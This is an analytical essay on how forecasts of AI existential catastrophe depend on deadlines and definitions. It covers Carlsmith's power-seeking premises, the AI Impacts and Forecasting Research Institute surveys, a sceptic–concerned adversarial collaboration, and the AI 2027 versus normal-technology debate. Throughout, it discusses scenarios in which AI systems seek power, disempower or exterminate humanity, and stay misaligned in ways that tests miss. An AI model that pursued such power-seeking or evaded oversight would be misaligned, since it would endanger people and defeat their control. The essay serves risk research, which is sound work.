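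The remaining probabilities need revising as well. Feasibility alone doesn't settle whether APS systems will seek power, but when and how they became feasible can be evidence about that. In 2021 the reviewers estimated the chance of catastrophe if APS systems became feasible sometime before 2070. A reader in 2026 needs the chance if they become feasible around now, through training large models on human writing and then on tasks.

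If advanced AI arrives around now, there is plenty of time for a catastrophe before 2070, so the deadline should no longer lower the later probabilities by much. Researchers would also have far less than the fifty years that Carlsmith thought might help them. Both changes are reasons to raise those probabilities.

An early arrival also undermines some of the reviewers' reasons for optimism. Aschenbrenner expected truly dangerous APS systems to come "quite a bit later than simpler AI systems", so people would have experience and better tools by then. He called this an important part of his optimism about alignment. When he calculated 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines, he changed only the chance of arrival. If APS systems arrive soon after the first very capable language models, he should probably raise some of the later probabilities too.

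Wallace suspected that nobody would learn how to build APS systems without also learning a lot about their goals, and he doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. An APS system built with today's methods would count against both views. If he responded by doubling his 30% for the third premise, his estimate with the first two premises certain would also double, to 43%. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why his 17% may understate the risk he would see if APS systems arrived when he had considered that very unlikely.

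Other evidence points towards lower figures. In *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the writer says they became less worried over the previous five years, mainly because of progress in aligning language models and because of what these models turned out to be like, since some of the writer's earlier concerns don't apply to them. The writer still guesses that the work of alignment is only about 10–20% complete and, at the current rate, won't be finished before superintelligence arrives. Someone could therefore lower their probability that alignment is extremely difficult and still raise their probability that people will fail to solve it in time.

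## How survey and tournament answers change with the window

Carlsmith's reviewers all answered for the same deadline, 2070, so their figures don't show whether a different deadline would have changed their answers. Other researchers have varied the window, the period in which a catastrophe must happen to count. Adding a window made almost no difference to the answers in a large survey of AI researchers. But in a forecasting tournament held the year before, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplied one group's median answer by nearly 4,000.

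### A hundred years or no limit

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named a cause of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

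| Cause named in the question | Window | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two questions differ only in the time window. Their median answers are the same, and their mean answers are 1.8 points apart. Individual answers varied so widely that random assignment alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

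The researchers may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, in which case removing the limit should add little. Their forecasts of AI progress partly support this. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which leaves 76 years for a catastrophe. But the 50% date for the automation of every *occupation* was 2116, even though the two milestones sound almost the same. Someone who believed the later date should give a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe over all time than over the next hundred years.

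Respondents may also have paid little attention to the window. Each saw only one version of the question, so nothing prompted them to think about how a different period would change their answer. Answers to the third question suggest that they weren't reasoning very precisely. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Yet the median was twice as high and the mean 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Mentioning a particular danger apparently changed the answers more than adding a hundred-year limit did.

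Or people may supply their own window. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" might think of the next few decades whether or not the question mentions a period. A better test would use a much longer window, such as the thousand years that a 2023 project asked sceptical and worried forecasters to consider.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a question that assumed machines able to do every task would exist at some point, without giving a date. They divided 100% among possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, with a median of 5%. This average is lower than either of the averages for "future AI advances", even though assuming that such machines arrive should normally make an AI catastrophe more likely. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes may have lowered the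 average.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about the survey, Grace correctly reasons that a 5% risk within a century implies a risk at least that high with no time limit. The reverse doesn't hold, and neither figure is an estimate of the risk by 2050.

Journalists mostly omitted the time window. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on the claim that there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines also omitted disempowerment, although some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

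The survey paper acknowledges that wording can matter a great deal, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The low answers came from people who first read the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the surveyed researchers' 5% stands for a minuscule chance, because someone who believed in 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%.

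AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the survey's undated question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Neither group was given a deadline, so the gap does not come from one, but the surveys differed in other ways. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a phrase about AI development being "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

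### By 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions. Writing with the institute, Hadshar reported the median answers on AI:

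| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

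These forecasters answered for all three years, so they could hardly overlook the window, which may be why it affected their answers so much more than in the AI Impacts survey. But the windows also differed from the survey's. Someone could consistently think that AI is almost harmless before 2030, that most of the danger comes later this century, and that little remains after 2123.

Both groups expected most of the century's extinction risk to come after 2050. Judging by the medians, superforecasters placed more than 90% of it after that date, and experts a little over 60%. The superforecasters also expected AGI late, giving it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. But they gave a 50% chance that what the institute called "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, so their arrival forecasts also depended on the definition.

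Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median probability of only 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters beat experts at this task only when predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so doing well at it might not be a sign of better judgment. One participant later wrote that there was barely any arguing in their part of the tournament.

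Afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts put it at 6% and 7%. Without the assumption, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% by 2100 and the same experts 2%. Assuming AGI therefore raised the superforecasters' answer for 2100 more than fourfold and tripled the experts' answer.

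The extra century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'. Only 23 experts answered, but they gave figures for both dates, so inattention is unlikely to explain why their two estimates are so close. They seem to have thought that AI would either destroy humanity fairly soon after AGI or probably not at all.

The comparison with and without AGI is flawed because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from *all* causes by 2100 at 1%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 6% as the equivalent figure for experts in all fields. Both figures match the answers that assumed AGI, so some of the apparent effect of assuming AGI may come from people who counted pandemics or nuclear war.

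By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

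These errors concern how fast AI improves, so they weaken the forecasts for particular years more than the forecasts that assume AGI. A superforecaster who now expects AGI by 2040 has good reason to raise the 0.38%, but not necessarily the 1% or 3%. The scoring also doesn't show who was right about the danger, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-run questions as a whole, and the institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their view of long-run risks.

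### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, to review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them. The group's final medians, from May 2023, were these:

| By 2070, given the earlier premises | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
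|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their answers give a 42% chance that APS systems become feasible, people want to build them and safe ones are much harder to make, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their optimism comes entirely from the later premises. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

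Good Judgment also asked the group about AGI. They gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming it existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of loss of control of AGI.

This 6% looks much higher than their dated answer, since dividing the 1% by their 80% for the arrival of APS systems gives about 1.3%. The later deadline is one possible reason for the difference, but the two questions also concern different kinds of AI. The 6% also comes from a single question, while people reached the 1% after judging six premises, which can lower an estimate.

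That last effect could be as large as the whole difference. Multiplying the six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% the group gave directly. The gap was wider for some individuals, including one superforecaster whose answers to the premises multiply to 0.4% but who put the overall risk at 15%. The extra 130 years may have raised the group's estimate, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

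Several groups have answered a question that assumes AGI by 2070. Samotsvety Forecasting, a small team with a strong forecasting record, answered a version with no deadline for the catastrophe.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety (11 people) | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | 38% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential | 2200 | 6% |
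| Tournament experts | Extinction | 2200 | 7% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 2200 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 1% |

The undated answer is by far the highest, but probably not mainly because it has no deadline. Samotsvety's members gave answers ranging from 4% to 98% to the same question. Existential catastrophe is also a broader category than extinction, so it should be more likely whatever the deadline.

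### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This definition covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than some others. Even so, these forecasts are far from the tournament superforecasters' 13% by 2070.

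Strictly speaking, the 80% is a forecast of what the panel will agree on. This distinction led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport answers to an earlier question with a similar structure, and it corrected its report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error.

In May and June the panel considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. The institute asked for separate answers depending on how far AI has come by 2030. In the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median experts' answers:

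| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to assuming that dangerous AI arrives by 2030. Even then, about half of the risk these experts see by 2100 falls after 2050, when such AI would have existed for at least twenty years. A forecast that counted only the first ten years after arrival, like several of Christiano's, would leave out about half of that risk or more.

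The 2% in the slow scenario includes risk from AGI, because most of the panel's experts expect AGI later this century anyway. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

Estimates for a short window can still be high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The estimates differ largely because the definitions do. The five-year study counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, while LEAP's threshold was the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million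 people. LEAP's experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

### Adding a date to an undated answer

The AI researchers' median and Carlsmith's original estimate of the risk by 2070 are both 5%, but neither confirms the other. The researchers' question had no deadline and covered any route from AI advances to extinction or disempowerment, whether or not it involved APS systems.

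There is some reason to read this survey's 5% as a figure for the next hundred years, because AI Impacts asked a comparable group about that period and got the same median. Nothing in the survey supports reading it as a figure for a shorter period. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction by 2050 was a little over a third of their median for 2100, and the superforecasters' was about a twelfth of theirs. If the researchers' 5% were a figure for 2100, applying the experts' ratio would put the risk by 2050 at about 1.8%, and applying the superforecasters' would put it at about 0.4%.

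## Whether sceptics and proponents disagree about the same claim

Sceptics and worried experts give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but the figures alone don't show why. A sceptic with a low figure may doubt that advanced AI will arrive by a given date, or doubt that it would be dangerous. They may also just be considering an earlier date than the person they are arguing with.

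### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. Any of these pairs of beliefs could produce those figures:

| What they disagree about | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 90% chance of arrival × 20% risk given arrival = 18% | 10% × 20% = 2% |
| Risk given arrival only | 90% × 20% = 18% | 90% × 2.2% = 2% |
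| Both | 90% × 20% = 18% | 40% × 5% = 2% |
| Nothing | 18% by 2100 | 2% by 2035, and each accepts the other's figure for the other's date |

A sceptic who doubts only that the AI will be built would become as worried as a proponent on learning that somebody had built it. One who doubts only that it is dangerous would hardly react, having expected it anyway. David Wallace, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, was closer to the first kind of sceptic, since he gave a lower overall probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith but a higher probability of catastrophe if the AI is built.

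We can tell these cases apart by having both people agree on what kind of AI they mean, what counts as a catastrophe and when the deadline is, then asking them again. Each gives a probability that the AI arrives by the deadline and a probability that, if it does, a catastrophe also happens by the deadline. Multiplying the two gives each person's total. If the totals match, the two people never disagreed, and if they differ, the separate probabilities show where the difference comes from.

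Giving sceptics and proponents the same deadline doesn't completely separate their views on timing from their views on danger, because if advanced AI arrives shortly before the deadline, little time is left for a catastrophe. A second question can help, with either no deadline or a fixed period after arrival. Both questions must ask about the same outcome, or nobody can tell whether the change in outcome or the change in period caused the answers to differ.

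### "More than 25 years"

In March 2016 the AI researchers' association AAAI sent a survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its only question was when "we" would achieve it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

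Etzioni reported the results in an MIT Technology Review article arguing that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that measure, about 92% of the respondents agreed with him. BioEdge repeated the figure and quoted one respondent: "Centuries most likely. But not never."

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, a computer scientist, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, though he was worried about the risk. Bostrom had written in his book *Superintelligence* that his argument did not assume a big breakthrough was near. He even thought surveys of AI researchers put too little probability on late arrival dates.

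Etzioni's figures therefore don't conflict with Bostrom's argument. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have put the chance of it destroying humanity at 1% or at 90%, and the survey would have recorded the same answer. The quarter who answered "never" did disagree with Bostrom about whether superintelligence would ever arrive, but even they could have agreed that it would be deadly if anyone built it.

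Dafoe and Russell cited a survey by Bostrom that, unlike Etzioni's, covered consequences. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is better evidence about the danger, but "on balance bad" is a much weaker outcome than existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, which would have been misleading too.

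In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom and agreed that claims about AI risk need data, but he didn't address the difference between a distant danger and no danger.

In 2014, some people warning about AI expected it later than their critics might have assumed. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that they both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to.

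### Doubting only the date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) state their scepticism about the arrival of AGI in their paper's title, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's contest, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must all happen by that year and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. For example, somebody has to invent the algorithms (60%), and the cost of running AGI has to fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%). Progress also has to avoid derailment by regulation (70%) and by war (70%). The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%.

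Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also agree with the judges that AGI is likely to come eventually and that it is a potential existential threat "worth worrying about today". They describe their disagreement as narrow, and it shrinks quickly as the deadline moves later. In the same paper they forecast a 41% chance of AGI by 2100, about a hundred times their figure for 2043. In a later comment, Sanders guessed 3% for 2053, saying that ten extra years would be a huge advantage.

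Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative" AGI strictly. It must do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale. A superhuman system that costs too much for ordinary work doesn't count. But a catastrophe might not require cheap AI. They themselves mention scenarios in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a virus that wipes out humanity, and they point out that cost is irrelevant there. They assume, however, that the judges are worried about AI taking over ordinary tasks in bulk.

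Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claim too much when they conclude that the fundamental problems of alignment and existential risk won't "press down on us" within twenty years. Several of their ten steps suppose that AGI already exists and concern whether something will stop it from spreading. If a company built an expensive superhuman system in 2040 and a war then cut off the supply of chips, they would count this as a future without transformative AGI, even though people would still have a superhuman system to control.

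### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The best attempt to find out what the two sides disagree about is an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

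Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

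All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excluded scenarios where people lose control of the future to AI but survive in large numbers, which Carlsmith would count.

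The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Hardly any of this change came from one side persuading the other. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that politicians and the public had begun taking AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. Some participants on opposite sides ended closer together than the medians, with the least worried concerned participant at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%.

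Some of the changes in estimates came from reading the question more carefully. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios where AI takes over but people don't immediately die out. A sceptic initially raised an estimate after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last humans died in 2120 or 2220.

Rosenberg and colleagues define powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%, so disagreement about arrival, on this definition, explains none of the gap between the groups' risk estimates. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its arrival figure gives a risk, if powerful AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.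 These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

But the two groups disagreed by centuries about when AI would overtake humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

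The groups agree about the arrival of AI that can do nearly all mental work, but their dates for AI that could overpower humanity are 405 years apart. The question about displacement isn't purely about arrival, however, because it also depends on whether AI has actually gained the power, not just whether it could. Some participants also didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

### A thousand years and a wider outcome

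In the project's widely quoted finding, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These similar estimates suggest that the two groups disagree mainly about timing, and that the sceptics expect much the same disaster but later.

However, Rosenberg and colleagues had widened the outcome as well as the window. Besides extinction, the bad outcomes included the human population falling below half its 2023 level and a severe drop in well-being. For a severe drop, the median country would have to rate its life below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the same bad outcomes in separate periods, which makes it possible to change the window alone:

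| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The periods don't add up exactly to the totals because each figure is a separate median.

The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider outcome by the same date, it is less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces that to 1.3 times. Measured as a ratio, the gap therefore narrowed more with the wider outcome than with the later deadline. Measured in percentage points, it grew from 20 to 27 with the wider outcome, then fell to 10 with the later deadline.

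Extending the sceptics' 0.12% at a constant yearly rate shows how far the thousand-year figure is from their view of extinction. From 2023 to 2100 is 77 years, so over a thousand years the risk would be

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^(1000/77) ≈ 1.5%.

That is a twentieth of 30%. The sceptics might expect the risk of extinction to rise after 2100, when AI has become more powerful, but the survey can't confirm this because Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction only up to 2100.

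The sceptics' answers about the wider outcome imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.10% this century, 0.13% in the next and 0.03% after that. If the 7.6% risk before 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, the total after a thousand years would be about 64%, more than twice the total they gave. They spread the danger over a much longer time than the concerned group, but they still expected the yearly risk to peak before 2200.

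The groups were also worried about different things. The sceptics thought the most likely bad outcome by 2100 was people deliberately using AI to cause great misery, for instance by creating a surveillance state. They gave this a 4% chance, twice the concerned group's figure. They gave 2.5% to AI making people miserable without anyone intending it, 1% to the population halving and well under 0.1% to all forms of extinction combined. The concerned group's largest figure was 12%, for AI intentionally causing extinction, which the sceptics put at about 0.02%.

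The sceptics' 30% includes a lot of risk that has little to do with Grace's or Carlsmith's argument. For example, a government using obedient AI to oppress its citizens would be a disaster, but AI would not have taken control from humans. The survey supports the claim that both groups see serious danger from AI over a thousand years, but not the stronger claim that their only disagreement about extinction is the date.

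### The sceptics' reasons

Many of the sceptics' arguments were about time. They thought AI would need people for a "long tail" of difficult tasks, as self-driving cars have, and that killing everyone would require robots much better than any likely to exist by 2100. They expected companies to adopt new systems slowly. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic, under the pseudonym James, said on a call that their view of existential risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

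Another, called Blake, questioned the deadline. Blake argued that an AI that wanted to kill everyone might be practically immortal, so "what would be the rush?" It could sterilise humanity slowly, over a period unrelated to a human lifespan. The moderator replied that the universe is expanding, so an AI trying to get as many resources as possible would lose some every year it waited, and that it would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival. Blake doubted that a superintelligence would have such a narrow aim.

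That part of Blake's reply would apply equally to an AI built in 2400, as would several other arguments from the sceptics. They thought that human extinction would help with only a small share of the vast number of goals an AI could have. They said an AI might be indifferent to people and leave them alone, just as people don't try to hunt down every cockroach. Others argued that an AI trained on human data would probably learn human values, or that violence and deception have too many drawbacks to be useful for most purposes.

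The concerned group relied on the point behind Grace's second claim, that most goals give a system a reason to seek resources, including resources people need to live. They also thought someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal.

Both kinds of doubt can contribute to one estimate, as the answers of a sceptic called Gus show. Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, but only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Other doubts must account for the factor of 30 between these figures, including whether a superintelligent AI could kill everyone if it tried and whether one would exist by 2100, which Gus did not consider inevitable. Someone who saw only the 0.5% could easily think that Gus considered dangerous goals almost impossible.

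### Grace's objections, sorted by time

Grace's objections to her own outline divide the same way. Some are reasons to expect AI to take power slowly. Others are reasons to think it wouldn't take power, or that it wouldn't matter much if it did.

One objection about speed is that people owe their power mostly to the knowledge society accumulates, and only slightly to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann "did not reduce it to an afternoon". An AI slightly smarter than any person should therefore not be able to outdo all of human technology by itself. But Grace writes that "in the long run, as they become more powerful", AI systems in such a world "might take power".

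She makes a similar point about the quantity of AI thinking. If advanced AI at first supplied only a tiny share of the world's mental work, it would be too weak to seize power quickly. In the future she describes, it takes several decades to supply most of that work, and by then people have long experience of stopping its attempts to gain power. She also argues that people with good AI tools might keep up with independent AI systems on important tasks, and that employers might avoid systems they can't trust. Even if independent systems eventually won, these factors would slow them down.

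These objections are strongest against a claim with a date. If Grace is right, a catastrophe within ten years of superhuman AI's arrival becomes much less likely. The probability of one ever happening falls less, since her third claim allows for a slow route. It still falls, because people can use the extra time to learn, pass laws or give human workers an advantage.

Her objections about goals don't depend on when AI systems are built. She wants "some good romance", and controlling the universe might help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that trying would be absurd. AI systems might reach the same conclusion about their own goals. They might also care only about the near future, just as a player trying to win a timed chess game has no use for resources that would take years to collect. If AI systems built in 2300 had goals like these, they would be no more likely to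 attempt a takeover than systems built in 2030.

Grace also objects that the whole argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet most people don't expect them to destroy the world. One could answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't intelligent or consistent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then include these differences and an explanation of why they matter. The argument would still need that explanation if its deadline were later.

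Grace also doubts that the more intelligent side always wins. She points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". This objection is harder to classify because, if intelligence matters less than money, allies and legal rights, AI systems might never gain control, or might gain it only after decades of acquiring them. Grace allows for the second possibility when she says that people might willingly hand power to persuasive AI systems.

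Someone who accepts only Grace's objections about speed can agree with a proponent who gives no date and disagree with one who predicts a catastrophe by 2040. Someone who accepts her objections about goals disagrees with both.

### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

In April 2025 two groups published different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes progress accelerating rapidly once AI automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

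That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), who came from both groups, published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long term.

Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, and do it faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

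They disagree about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think nobody can create strong AGI just by building bigger models in a laboratory, because AI systems would have to learn from use in the real world, and that limits how fast they can improve.

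Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with proponents about more than the date, unlike Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who doubt the date and little else. AI could stop being a "normal" technology without causing a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with proponents about how to keep AI safe, and would still disagree if both sides accepted the same date.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept, as does *AI 2027*, that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. Both support safeguards that work even when a system has the wrong goals. Kapoor and Narayanan think such safeguards can help manage the effects of AI without a solution to alignment. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects the safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

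The two sides are closer on the second claim in Grace's outline, about bad goals, than on the third, about whether AI systems with bad goals could take control. (Being misaligned is much less extreme than wanting an outcome as bad as an empty universe.) *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response from the *AI 2027* side, likewise combines objections about speed with one that involves no date. It rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's claims that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on its progress, and also their claim that control is sufficient without alignment.

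The test is hard to complete for Kapoor and Narayanan. One could ask them how likely a catastrophe would be if strong AGI arrived by 2035, but they say their framework would have failed or stopped being useful in that world, so they would have to answer without some of the beliefs that make them optimistic now. A gradual route to strong AGI fits their framework better, but they consider its endpoint too far away to foresee or plan for. They don't give a probability of catastrophe for either case.

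### The disagreements that remain

The institute's two groups disagreed about the same claim, extinction by 2100. They used the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, and they agreed about when powerful AI would arrive, yet their median estimates differed by a factor of about 170. Part of the disagreement is still about time, specifically how long AI will take to go from doing most mental work to being able to overpower humanity. The rest is about what goals such an AI would have and whether people could control it.

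The project's results don't show how much of the disagreement is about timing and how much is about goals and control. The survey of long-run outcomes didn't include the most useful question, how likely extinction is if AI ever becomes able to overpower humanity. An answer of 20% from the sceptics would mean that most of the dispute is about timing, while an answer of 1% would mean that it is mostly about goals and control. Their written arguments suggest that both matter.

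Sceptics and proponents disagree at least mainly about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast for and against worrying about AI, also finds that the two sides differ mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and less in their moral views.

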